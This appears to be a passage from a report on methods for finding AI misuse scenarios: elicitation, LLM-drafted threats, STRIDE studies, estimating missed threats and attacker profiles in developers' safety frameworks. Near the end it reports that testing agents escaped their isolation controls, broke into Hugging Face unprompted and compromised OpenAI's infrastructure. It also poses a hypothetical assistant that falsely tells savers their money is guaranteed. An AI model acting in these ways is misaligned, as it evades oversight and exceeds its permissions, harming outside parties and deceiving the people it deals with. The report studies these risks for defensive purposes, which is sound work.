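The wording of the questions greatly affects the answers. One researcher spent half an hour talking with participants about how they protected their privacy, but when asked what privacy meant to them, the participants said almost nothing. Researchers had more success asking about bad experiences, uncomfortable situations or things people disliked about a product. They also asked what precautions people took, because a precaution often reveals a threat. For example, if a saver never answers calls from unknown numbers, a developer could ask what happened the last time she did.

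People cannot report threats they haven't noticed. Researchers found that some participants used smart televisions without realising that the sets were connected to the internet. An interviewer could mention the connection, but that might create a worry the participant didn't have before. The widower in the engineer's story cannot report the threat either, because he believes what the assistant tells him about his daughter, who might be a better person to ask.

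Researchers sometimes rely on other people's accounts, for example by asking case managers about migrants or teachers and parents about children. This is easier to arrange and may spare vulnerable people from harm, but the researchers hear about the experience second-hand. If they work through a charity, the staff who helped to find participants may also hope for a particular result.

Usman and colleagues interviewed researchers, so their study doesn't show how many misuse scenarios savers or other exposed people would contribute. Building trust with a community can also take much longer than a product launch allows. A developer could instead interview people between releases and bring their accounts to later staff sessions.

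### Drafting threats with language models

Language models could produce a first list of scenarios in minutes. Several threat modelling tools already use them this way, including STRIDE GPT, which takes a description of a system and lists possible threats under the six STRIDE headings.

Language models are attractive because they can describe a threat specifically enough for a design team to test. *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, a set of workshop slides by Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues, gives the example of a system that recognises faces. A traditional tool might report only "User can be spoofed", while a language model can describe someone using a good photograph of the owner to get into a device.

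Other drafts in the slides were less useful. ChatGPT suggested a brute-force attack, in which someone keeps guessing, and recommended the standard defence of limiting attempts. STRIDE GPT listed a precaution as a threat: "log all successful and failed authentication attempts". According to the slides, a useful description should identify the flaw and a remedy, explain why the threat matters, and fit the particular system. The slides support this with examples and include no measurements.

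*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) measured how well people checked threats with and without a language model's help, although the researchers had already written the threats. In a pilot study, 41 master's students read about two software systems and decided which of 20 threats, ten real and ten bogus, were realistic. Some students had a diagram, some could consult GPT-3.5, some had both and some had neither. The last column below gives precision, the share of accepted threats that were real, calculated from the group averages.

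| Help available | Real threats accepted, out of 10 | Bogus threats accepted, out of 10 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 70% |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 63% |
| Language model | 9.4 | 4.7 | 67% |
| Diagram and language model | 8.1 | 7.4 | 52% |

Students who used the model without a diagram missed very few real threats, and their precision was only slightly lower than for students with no help. Students who had both the model and a diagram did much worse. Their precision was close to the 50% that accepting all 20 threats would give, so they were barely separating real threats from bogus ones.

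The groups were small, and most students who used the model knew little about security. All of them accepted its first answer. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so a current model might give much better advice. Developer staff could still accept that advice too readily, particularly if they know as little about fraud as these students knew about security. If staff wrote their own scenarios before seeing a model's list, they would at least have something to compare it with.

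More recent results are also mixed. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) evaluates how well eight models, in 52 configurations, sort threats into the STRIDE categories. Models with extra training in telecommunications or cybersecurity did not consistently beat general ones. Larger models usually did better, but not consistently or by enough to make threat modelling reliable. However, sorting threats is a narrower task than inventing them, and a model that confuses two STRIDE categories could still suggest a good misuse scenario.

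None of these tests asked a model how criminals might use an AI system against other people. A developer could run its own comparison by giving the same description of the assistant to a staff group, a panel of specialists and a language model. It would then need a way to score the three lists of scenarios. *ThreMoLIA* (2025), a plan for a threat modelling tool that uses language models, notes that security engineering also has this problem because it has no agreed benchmark for judging a threat model, and the first step in the paper's evaluation plan is to create one.

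## How much the methods miss

Security researchers score a list of threats by asking reviewers which entries are valid. Some also compare the list with a reference list, which should contain every valid threat. Suppose the developer's staff spend four hours on the hypothetical assistant and write 25 misuse scenarios, of which reviewers accept 20. The reviewers' reference list has 50 scenarios, including those 20, so the staff missed 30.

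| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Valid scenarios listed ÷ all scenarios listed | 20 ÷ 25 = 80% |
| Recall | Valid scenarios listed ÷ all scenarios on the reference list | 20 ÷ 50 = 40% |
| Productivity | Valid scenarios listed ÷ hours spent | 20 ÷ 4 = 5 an hour |

Reviewers can calculate precision and productivity from the staff's list alone. Recall also requires a reference list of the scenarios staff should have found, and nobody has one for AI misuse. Without it, a developer can learn whether most of its scenarios are good and how quickly staff produced them, but not how many they missed. The measured results therefore come from security engineering, where researchers study attacks on ordinary software.

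### Threats missed with the catalogue open

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students apply STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types, to a system for publishing digital newspapers. The students worked in teams of three to five and could consult a published catalogue of threats. Two of the researchers listed the threats in the catalogue that applied to the system and marked the teams' reports against that list.

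In the first two years of the study, ten teams found an average of 21 valid threats, missed 39 and listed five that were wrong. Their average precision was 81% and their average recall 36%. One team, which found 53 threats and missed only two, raised the average recall a lot. Based on the published counts, the median team's recall was about 26%.

The students could have looked up every threat they missed. Scandariato and colleagues found no threat that teams consistently forgot, and thought the number of threats had overwhelmed them. A team that checked each element of its diagram separately would have had to consider 214 threats on average, and the largest diagram would have taken one analyst up to 26 working days. Teams found 1.8 valid threats per person-hour, excluding the time they spent writing them up. Teams that worked longer did not find more threats.

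The students also seemed unaware of how much they had missed. They rated the work as easy or of normal difficulty, and the researchers got the same impression when they discussed the results at the final exams. Teams that found the threat-hunting step harder tended to find more valid threats, possibly because they better understood how much there was to find.

The 36% reflects only how thoroughly students worked through known threats, because the marking scheme counted a threat as valid only if it matched an entry in the catalogue. A team that thought of a new attack would have received no credit for it.

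In the third year, 16 students analysed a version of the system with added security controls. Their precision was 76%, recall was 31%, and productivity was 0.5 valid threats an hour. Because there were only four teams and one marker, these results mainly suggest that the low recall was not specific to the first version.

A method with low recall can still be useful. The third-year teams also wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Before, every team neglected how users would prove their identity, although the researchers had explicitly asked for this. Afterwards, the teams asked for passwords that are hard to guess and for ways to stop impostors posing as the newspaper. This suggests that a team can miss most of a catalogue and still improve on its first ideas, but the evidence is weak because a second attempt would probably have been better anyway, and no group made one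 without STRIDE.

### STRIDE, Security Cards and personas compared

*Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) describes an experiment in which the Software Engineering Institute compared three methods with more than 250 people, from novices to professionals. Each team learned one method and applied it to one system, then learned another method and applied it to a second. The systems were an aircraft maintenance app and a drone. The researchers' reference list consisted of the types of threat that professionals had identified.

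Shevchenko, Frye and Woody (2018), in *Threat Modeling: Evaluation and Recommendations*, summarise the error rates, which appear below with Mead's findings on consistency.

| Method | Teams | Wrong threats | Valid threats | Consistency between teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 13 | Moderately few | Misses a moderately high share | Varies greatly |
| Security Cards | 23 | Many | Nearly all types | Varies substantially |
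| Persona non grata | 17 | Few | Only a subset of types | Highest of the three |

The columns on wrong and valid threats draw on more than one experiment. Shevchenko, Frye and Woody cite one source for STRIDE's error rates and another for those of the cards and personas, and they caution that no comprehensive study covers all the methods they evaluate.

Mead reports that no method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. The finding that Security Cards uncovered nearly all the types is consistent with this, because it describes what the method could turn up across many teams. If each team has a 30% chance of reporting any given type of threat, one team will find about 30% of the types, three teams working separately will find about 66% between them, and 23 teams will find almost all of them. A developer that runs one session with the cards should expect the result for one team.

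The best method could therefore depend on how many sessions a developer can hold. If it can hold only one, personas are attractive because it knows roughly what kind of list it will get. If it can hold five, the cards may be better because different groups will probably find different threats. Five groups using personas could keep finding the same subset of threats unless the organisers assign very different attackers.

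It is also unclear how many of the cards' false positives were really wrong. The cards led teams to report many threat types the professionals had not listed, and Mead says such extra threats "may be false positives or just unusual". If some were valid, the cards were more precise than they appear and the professionals' list was incomplete. The problem would be worse for AI misuse, because professionals have much less experience to draw on for a reference list.

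Mead expected that combining cards and personas would give a fuller and more consistent list, but Shevchenko, Frye and Woody describe the study of that hybrid method as inconclusive.

There is less evidence on attack trees, which work back from a harm, and misuse cases, which reverse a system's intended uses. Scandariato and colleagues cite an experiment with 63 students in which Opdahl and Sindre compared the two methods. Attack trees seemed to produce more threats, but Opdahl and Sindre did not assess whether the threats were correct.

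### Long lists and vague threats

A longer list can contain fewer valid threats. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) reports this result from two automotive industry teams that analysed a phone app for updating a vehicle's software. One team, with three members, used ordinary STRIDE and ranked the threats afterwards. The other, with four members, used a "risk-first" version in which participants decide what most needs protection and then look only for threats to it. Each team had three hours of training and up to six hours for the analysis.

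| | STRIDE team | Risk-first team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats documented | 27 | 13 | |
| Too vague to judge | 15 | 0 | |
| Valid | 12 | 13 | 6 |
| Valid, high priority | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Valid, medium priority | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Valid, low priority | 6 | 4 | 2 |

One of the STRIDE team's vague entries read, "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The risk-first team described the same threat with a specific route to the data. Its members had discussed whether an attack was feasible, and they left out several other threats that they decided were not.

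Tuma and colleagues give both teams a precision of 100% because they count vague threats as neither right nor wrong. Counting those threats as wrong would lower the STRIDE team's precision to 44%. For AI misuse, the stricter count seems fairer because testers need specific scenarios.

The result supports starting with what matters most, as Meta does with catastrophic outcomes. But it comes from two teams, and one of the people who devised the risk-first version co-wrote the study. Tuma and colleagues say that how each team worked together might explain some of the differences. They didn't measure recall, so they cannot say how many high-priority threats both teams missed.

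Nobody seems to have repeated that comparison. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated a different experiment, from 2018, in which students examined either each element of a diagram or each interaction between elements. In the replication, 45 students, nearly all working in pairs, analysed a home monitoring system.

| | Precision, original | Precision, replication | Valid threats an hour, original | Valid threats an hour, replication |
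|---|---|---|---|---|
| Element by element | 62% | 40% | 4.35 | 2.5 |
| Interaction by interaction | 58% | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The element-by-element version of STRIDE did slightly better than the other version in the original study and slightly worse in the replication. Neither difference was statistically significant, but Mbaka and Tuma could not show that the two versions were equivalent either. Results varied much more between pairs of participants than between versions, with precision ranging from zero to 87%. One pair listed 70 threats, of which seven were valid. A developer would probably gain more from giving the exercise to several groups than from choosing carefully between versions of STRIDE.

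Productivity figures from different studies are also hard to compare because Scandariato and colleagues counted every team member's hours, whereas the other two studies counted the hours a team spent together. Tuma and colleagues' three-person STRIDE team found three valid threats an hour, or about one per person-hour, compared with 1.8 for the students.

### Gaps that readers do not notice

An older experiment suggests that a manager who reviews a list may not notice what its writers missed. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people to judge a fault tree of the reasons a car might fail to start. A fault tree groups the possible causes of a failure into branches, much as an attack tree groups an attacker's options. The researchers varied the tree's structure and examined how this affected people's estimates of how likely the different causes were.

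According to the abstract of *Fault Trees*, people were "quite insensitive" to what the researchers had left out of the tree. Adding detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches made little difference to their judgements, but splitting one branch into two made people think the problem it described was more important.

The experiment was about cars, and most participants had presumably seen one fail to start. They could have thought of a flat battery without the diagram. A manager reading a list of AI misuses has much less experience to compare it with, so missing entries should be at least as hard to notice.

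The attack tree for the investment fraud left out hiring people to write to savers, but it still looked complete because every step had at least two options.

STRIDE's six headings could give the same false reassurance, since a table with an entry in every cell looks finished. Participants often end a session when they run out of ideas, but that is not good evidence of completeness either.

Splitting a branch could also distort priorities. Suppose one version of the developer's list has a single entry for investment fraud, while another has separate entries for false investment advice, fake trading accounts and recovery fees. Managers who read the second version may assign more testing to fraud, although the danger is the same.

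Asking a manager to check the finished list of misuse scenarios is a weak safeguard. A better check is to have a second group write its own list before seeing the first. The organisers can then compare the two lists and estimate how many scenarios neither group found.

### Estimating what two groups both missed

To estimate how much they have missed, software inspectors use capture-recapture, a method biologists developed to count animals. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and release them. If half the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

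Suppose one group of staff finds 20 valid scenarios, a second finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The first group found ten of the second group's 15, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the scenarios that exist, its 20 must be two-thirds of the total:

Estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the groups found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different scenarios, so the estimate is that there are five more that neither found. The organisers can make this estimate without a reference list. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) gives the three counts the method requires: the defects that only the first inspector found, those that only the second found, and those that both found. In the example these are ten, five and ten.

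The calculation also assumes that the groups are independent, so that a scenario found by one group is no more likely than any other to be on the second group's list. Two groups from the same company will rarely meet this condition. Suppose there are 60 scenarios, but 30 depend on knowledge of financial crime that no employee has. The groups could find 20 and 15 of the others, with ten in common, which would give an estimated total of 30. Having found 25 between them, they would think they had missed five scenarios when they had missed 35.

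The estimate can be far too low even if the staff are capable of finding every scenario. For example, two groups working separately might both have an 80% chance of finding each of 20 obvious scenarios and a 10% chance of finding each of 20 obscure ones.

| | Obvious | Obscure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios that exist | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found by each group, on average | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Found by both | 12.8 | 0.2 | 13 |
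| Found by at least one | 19.2 | 3.8 | 23 |

The estimated total is 18 × 18 ÷ 13, or about 25. The developer would conclude that it had found 23 of 25 scenarios, when there were actually 40. Nearly all the overlap comes from the obvious scenarios, which makes the groups look more thorough than they are.

Tuma and colleagues' two teams found 12 and 13 valid threats, with six in common. The same formula gives an estimated total of 26, of which the teams found 19. For high-priority threats alone, it gives 4 × 8 ÷ 4 = 8, which suggests that the risk-first team found them all. That is probably too optimistic. Both teams began with the people and services outside the system, where several high-priority threats were, so some of the overlap came from starting in the same place.

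Groups that work very differently can make the estimate too high instead. The risk-first team deliberately skipped some low-priority threats, which reduced its overlap with the other team and would inflate the estimated number of those threats. The two teams had no medium-priority threats in common, so for those the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

Organisers must also decide when two scenarios are the same. One group may have written about Dana, the former investment seller who needs help with conversation, while the other wrote about a criminal company that wants to cut its wage bill. If the organisers count two more such pairs as matches, the overlap rises from 10 to 12 and the estimated total falls to 25. If they count two fewer, the overlap falls to 8 and the total rises to 37.5. They should settle the rule before they see the lists, and remove invalid scenarios before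 they look for matches.

The estimate of missed scenarios is most useful to a developer when it is high. If two groups of similar employees have only three scenarios in common, they have probably missed many. Nearly complete overlap could mean that they found almost everything or that they think alike. Choosing one group from the engineers and another from outside fraud specialists would make the result more informative, although both could still overlook the same misuse.

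Some software testers use a related method based on how often each result appears. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) compares automated testing to discovering species. If many kinds of behaviour have appeared only once in a long series of tests, others probably remain undiscovered. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses the number of failure types seen exactly once to put an upper limit on the probability of encountering an unseen type. Its simulations repeatedly draw 3,000 sessions at random from a collection of 4,961.

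A workshop has no equivalent of that collection. Staff don't draw misuse scenarios at random from all possible ones, and what one person says affects what others think of. The method also estimates how often unseen failures occur, whereas a developer may care most about a misuse that happens once and does enormous harm. A company could apply the method to usage records from its released assistant, but the result would describe current users rather than future attackers.

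### What developers publish about finding unknown risks

The public frameworks contain little about looking for risks that developers have missed, whatever developers do internally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work, or worked at the time, for SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk.

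The median score on risk identification was 16%. OpenAI scored highest, at 32%, and Cohere, Microsoft and Naver scored lowest, at 7% each. The scores rate the commitments in a company's document, not the share of risks the company found. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 47%.

All 12 companies scored between 0% and 10% for processes to identify unknown risks. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentioned possible tests for "emerging risks", but Stelling and colleagues found no framework with an explicit process for discovering new categories of risk. Nine companies monitored two to four areas of risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining what they had left out.

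Companies scored somewhat better on risk modelling, which includes working out how a risk could lead to harm. Meta received 41%, partly because it publishes threat scenarios, and xAI received 31%. No company published the probability and severity of its scenarios.

Stelling and colleagues assessed documents, so a company with excellent private workshops could score zero. They also checked only whether a framework contained a commitment, not whether the process would work. They disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. Some of the documents are out of date. They used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, and the Meta outcome they quote matches the wording of Meta's first framework. Meta might score higher for the workshops in version 2.

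Even with these reservations, it is striking that no company scored above 10%. Without revealing any scenarios, developers could publish how many groups wrote them and how much the groups' lists overlapped. This would give readers at least some evidence about what a developer might have missed.

### From a known design to a general-purpose model

None of the experiments measured how well people find misuses of a general-purpose AI model. Participants worked on systems with a stated purpose and, in most cases, a diagram and a catalogue of known attacks. A general-purpose assistant has far more uses than its diagram shows. If students missed most of the attacks in a catalogue they had been given, developer staff who have to think of misuses themselves could easily miss a larger share.

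Frontier companies could also get better results, since they have specialists who investigate abuse and can spend far longer on the problem than a student team. The seven automotive participants produced no threats that reviewers judged incorrect, although many were vague. Experience might also improve recall, but Tuma and colleagues did not measure it.

Missing a scenario may also matter less than missing a software threat. If staff list investment fraud but forget romance scams, a test of whether the assistant will sustain a deceptive conversation for several weeks still covers much of both, and the same safeguards might stop both. A developer could therefore miss a large share of scenarios and still run most of the tests it needs. An omission would matter more if the forgotten scenario were the only one that required a particular combination of abilities, such as conversation and account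 access.

A developer can therefore learn very little about its own list from the exact percentages. The general pattern is more likely to apply: separate teams find different threats, authors and readers overlook gaps, and a list's length is a poor guide to its quality. These findings depend more on how people search and judge than on the design of a newspaper system or a car.

A developer could begin to measure its recall by keeping a dated copy of its list and comparing it with the misuses found after release. If the abuse team discovers 12 different misuses in the first year and 7 were on the list, recall for those misuses is 58%. This figure would leave out misuses that nobody attempted or that the abuse team failed to detect. It would also help little with catastrophic misuse, because a developer cannot wait for several catastrophes to find out how many it had predicted.

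## How assumptions about attackers change the scenarios

Two groups of staff could produce almost identical lists of misuse scenarios because both imagined the same attacker, perhaps an amateur working alone. If both had imagined a criminal company instead, their lists might still have matched but contained different scenarios. Developers often describe the assumed attacker vaguely in their published policies, or not at all.

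### Attackers in the published policies

Zhang, who devised the six attributes for rating attackers, also collected every passage in which 12 developers' safety policies describe the attackers they have in mind for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The survey covers policies published by 21 April 2026. The table paraphrases seven entries.

| Developer | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks |
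|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | A moderately skilled person, such as one with undergraduate-level knowledge of offensive cyber work |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree; moderately resourced teams with expert support | No description |
| Google DeepMind | Attackers with low to medium resources | Well-resourced state attackers |
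| Magic | A malicious non-expert or expert | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill; well-resourced groups with high skill | Only a comparison with teams of human experts |
| Microsoft | People with a scientific or technical education; experts with doctorates | Attackers ranging from low-skilled to expert and well resourced |
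| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background; experts | "Unilateral actors"; professional hackers |

Only Magic's cyber entry gives the attacker's education, time and money. For most of the others, a tester has to guess what "expert" or "well-resourced" means. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker in either domain. Zhang adds that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely published nothing on the subject. These developers arguably need such descriptions most, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

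Some of these policies specify attackers less clearly than the table suggests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions "unilateral actors" when explaining what could go wrong, but its cyber thresholds describe only what the model can do. Meta says its scenarios distinguish between high- and low-skilled attackers. Its chemical and biological scenarios do, but its cyber scenarios name no attacker and concern whether AI would make the attack much cheaper or faster. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum reproduces it, doesn't name an attacker either, so the state attackers in the table seem to come from another part of the policy.

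The OpenAI entry may also be out of date. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to explain how its practices fit new laws. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its first framework.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum found that cyber thresholds in developers' frameworks mostly concern low-skilled attackers. The frameworks generally don't set thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, although the Forum acknowledges that such attackers may be able to do the most harm. Amazon's framework is a partial exception because it considers a moderately skilled attacker.

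Many frameworks also have a threshold for models that can carry out a whole cyberattack without human help. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the company's critical cyber threshold, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An attacker with such a model needs less technical skill, but still chooses the target and decides how much time and money to spend.

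### How the profile moves the bottleneck

The bottleneck depends on the attacker, so help that gives one group a lot of uplift may give another none. In the investment fraud, the two fraudsters can win the trust of 60 savers a year and take payments from 400 without help. The assistant raises those limits to 6,000 and 20,000. Now change one assumption about the pair at a time:

- **Skill:** one of them can program, and has automated payments so that they can handle 5,000 a year.
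- **Organisation:** they employ 200 people to write to savers, and these writers win the trust of 6,000.
- **Time:** they have one month instead of a year, and savers take six weeks to trust a stranger.

The table shows how many households each version of the pair could defraud. All the figures are invented.

| Attackers | No assistant | Assistant holds conversations | Assistant handles payments | Assistant does both |
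|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 60 | 400 | 60 | 6,000 |
| Pair who can program | 60 | 5,000 | 60 | 6,000 |
| Pair with 200 writers | 400 | 400 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Pair with one month | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the developer considers only the original pair and stops the assistant from handling payments. The original pair's victims would fall from 6,000 to 400, but the pair who can program would still defraud 5,000 households because they never needed help with payments. To stop them, the developer would have to restrict the conversations, for example by limiting how many strangers an account can write to.

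That limit would not hinder the pair with 200 writers, who already have enough people to hold the conversations. Payments are what constrain them, so the block on payments works well against them. Meta seems to have a similar organisation in mind for part of its fraud scenario, since one of its example capabilities would let scam centres move money faster than they could by hand.

The pair with one month get no uplift for this fraud, because the assistant can't make savers trust them sooner. They would probably try something quicker, such as pretending to be a relative in trouble. A safeguard that looks for weeks of persuasion would miss them, so the group needs to write a separate scenario.

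An attacker's skill also determines which safeguards they can get around. When Meta offers a model only through its own service, it considers attackers who use advanced prompting to get past the safeguards. If it releases the weights, it also considers attackers who can change the model's behaviour through further training. The programmer might be able to do that, but Dana, the former investment seller who uses only the ordinary app, could not.

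Zhang compares how testers might assess a model's usefulness to two attackers, a radicalised graduate researcher and a criminal group of five. The researcher already knows the subject, so Zhang suggests using expert participants to test whether the model helps with planning. The criminals have money and technical skill but know little about their targets. For them, Zhang suggests testing over several sessions whether the model fills that gap. Labelling both attackers "moderately capable" in a policy would hide this difference. Zhang also proposes giving the model any steps the attacker would already know, so that it doesn't fail a test on something the attacker needs no help with.

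The number of attempts allowed in a test is also an assumption about the attacker. If a model has a 5% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is 23% in five attempts and over 99% in 100. A patient attacker with money could make 100 attempts, but testers can't tell from the word "well-resourced" whether to allow five or 100, and their choice can determine whether the model reaches a threshold.

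### Attackers who can already do the harm

Meta's "net new" criterion depends on the scale, attacker and cost that a scenario describes. OpenAI uses almost the same wording and says Meta's framework informed its criteria.

A small change to the description of the attackers can therefore decide whether a scenario stays on the list. Suppose a group describes the harm as 400 households losing their savings in a year, leaving aside whether that is catastrophic. The scenario drops out if the attackers are the pair with 200 writers, who can already do this, but stays if they are the original pair, who can defraud only 60 households.

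Participants could bring back the larger operation by changing the description to 6,000 households, or to 400 households without the wage bill. The criminals and the assistant are the same in every version.

A group that asks only whether an attacker can already do the harm will tend to remove scenarios with skilled attackers, who can already do a great deal. This may be one reason why cyber thresholds concentrate on low-skilled attackers, although the Forum doesn't suggest it. The criterion doesn't require excluding skilled attackers. One of Meta's biological scenarios, for example, concerns a well-resourced group whose work AI would speed up. Before anyone crosses out a scenario, the facilitator should ask whether the assistant would let the same attacker do more harm, or do it more cheaply.

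### Many novices or a few skilled groups

Suppose 10,000 novices and five skilled groups might attempt a particular kind of attack. These figures are also invented.

| | Novices | Skilled groups |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 10,000 | 5 |
| Share who try | 1% | 40% |
| Attempts | 100 | 2 |
| Chance of success without AI | 2% | 50% |
| Chance of success with AI | 4% | 60% |
| Extra successes expected | 2 | 0.2 |
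| Harm from each success | $1 million | $20 million |
| Expected added harm | $2 million | $4 million |

AI doubles a novice's chance of success and raises a skilled group's by only a fifth. But it adds twice as much expected harm through skilled groups as through novices, because skilled groups try more often and do more damage when they succeed. A developer that compared only relative uplift would wrongly treat novices as the greater concern.

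The answer would change if AI also encouraged more novices to try. If the share who try rose from 1% to 3%, novices would make 300 attempts and succeed 12 times, and the added harm from them would be $10 million. An ordinary uplift trial would not detect this effect, because researchers ask every participant to attempt the task.

Concentrating on novices is sensible, partly because there are so many of them that small gains can add up. The Frontier Model Forum also suggests that skilled, well-resourced attackers may get less immediate value from AI tools and may pay more attention to international norms. It doesn't settle how developers should define uplift spread across many novices, as opposed to uplift that helps one attacker act on a large scale.

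Developers can also recruit novices and measure how much a model helps them. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to several frontier models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only internet search. However, answering questions correctly is much easier than carrying out an attack.

Measuring success itself would be harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 2% to 4%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,100 novices with the model and 1,100 without. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take nearly 400 skilled groups on each side. In the example, only five such groups exist, and none would volunteer. Developers can use legitimate experts as stand-ins, but must still judge how closely those experts resemble attackers.

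Novices are easier to study than experts, but not necessarily more dangerous. Results from novices may also reveal little about experts, who want different help. A model that cannot get a beginner through a difficult task might still save an experienced team months of work. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

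Nobody has reliable figures for how many attackers there are or how often they would try, so a workshop can't calculate which attacker profiles to use. If there is time for only two, one novice and one skilled group will probably produce a more varied list of scenarios than two novices.

### Attackers who work for the developer

None of the attackers in Zhang's table is identified as an employee of the developer. Staff may be uncomfortable writing a scenario about a colleague, or may assume the security team has already written one. But an employee may be able to do things no customer can. Suppose a support engineer can read the assistant's notes on savers and raise the limit on how many strangers an account can write to. With the engineer's help, Dana gets a list of people with money and an account with a higher limit, even though her own skill and budget haven't changed.

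Training the assistant to refuse suspicious requests would not stop the engineer from reading the notes. The developer would need to log what staff look at, and could require a second person to approve any change to an account's limits.

Developers consider insiders to some extent. OpenAI says its approach to models with critical capabilities must withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". Meta has controls to protect model weights from internal and external attackers, and plans to assess catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. However, none of its published chemical, biological or cyber scenarios specifies an employee as the attacker.

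Scenario writers could borrow from work on security. Zhang describes a RAND Corporation report on how attackers might steal model weights. The report places insiders in the third of five attacker tiers, together with cybercrime syndicates.

An ordinary workshop might also reasonably leave out insider attackers, because a detailed account of how to abuse staff access would circulate among the people who have that access. A few members of the security team could write these scenarios separately, but they would have to share enough detail with the people who design the tests and safeguards.

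### Harm that nobody intended

Participants who begin by asking who the attacker is will probably miss harm that no person intends. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had instructed them to target it. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test the risks fully. The agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

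Hugging Face suffered a break-in even though no attacker was using the system. That was not strictly misuse, but a developer still needs to include such incidents on some list.

OpenAI had partly foreseen this in its April 2025 framework, which described models that could bypass technical controls such as isolated test environments and monitoring. The framework required safeguards against "misaligned" models, which cause harm on their own, before large-scale internal use of models with high cyber capability. In that passage, OpenAI described the danger of losing its ability to track and limit other risks but did not mention a break-in at another company.

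OpenAI lists different safeguards for malicious users and misaligned models. It can guard against malicious users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and giving access only to trusted people. It can guard against a misaligned model by limiting the model's permissions and having people and other AI systems oversee the model's actions.

The investment fraud scenario could also occur without a user who intends fraud. Suppose an honest financial adviser asks the hypothetical assistant to sign up as many clients as possible. After a few weeks of conversations, the assistant starts telling savers that their money is guaranteed, because those who hear this invest sooner. The adviser's request was harmless, so the assistant had no reason to refuse it, and a check on the adviser's identity would find nothing wrong. Someone who read a sample of the conversations might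 notice the false promise.

Staff could look for similar cases by crossing out the attacker in each scenario on their finished list and asking whether the harm could still happen.

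## Whether the scenarios are realistic

Some scenarios on a finished list will describe things that no attacker could do or would bother to do, and a developer with limited time for testing needs a way to recognise them. Calling a scenario unrealistic can mean that the AI system can't do its part, that a real attacker would choose another method, or that nobody has ever done it. Each objection needs different evidence. The hypothetical assistant could do everything the widower's son needs in the engineer's story, and he has an obvious motive, but a search for past cases might find none. Criminals have sent forged bank letters for years, but a fraudster who already has a good template gains little from an AI system that can write another.

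### From possible to documented

Goldstein and Sastry give each objection its own stage in their test of malicious use.

| Stage | Question | Main methods | What a "no" leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Can the system do this at all? | Red-teaming by people or by other AI models | Better prompts, added tools or further training might still bring out the ability |
| Performance | Does it do this well enough for an attacker to choose it? | Fixed sets of test questions; experiments; estimates of the attacker's costs and gains | Results may not carry over to real crimes, and attackers may have a version without safeguards |
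| Observed use | Do people do this in practice? | Monitoring by the developer; investigations by journalists and researchers; incident databases | Attackers hide what they do, and may take up a later system |

One success is enough to show that a misuse is plausible, and a near miss can be enough too. Goldstein and Sastry suggest a safety margin, under which testers count a misuse as plausible if later improvements could make it succeed. If the assistant could keep up a deceptive conversation for four weeks, and savers take six weeks to trust a stranger, a cautious developer would keep the investment fraud on its list. A failure is stronger evidence that a misuse is implausible when testers have trained the model to do the task and it still can't.

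Staff who rely on judgement instead of the test can easily be wrong, because experts' sense of what AI can do goes out of date. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* describes a survey in which experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) expected certain worrying capabilities no earlier than 2030, but other research indicated that models already had some of them.

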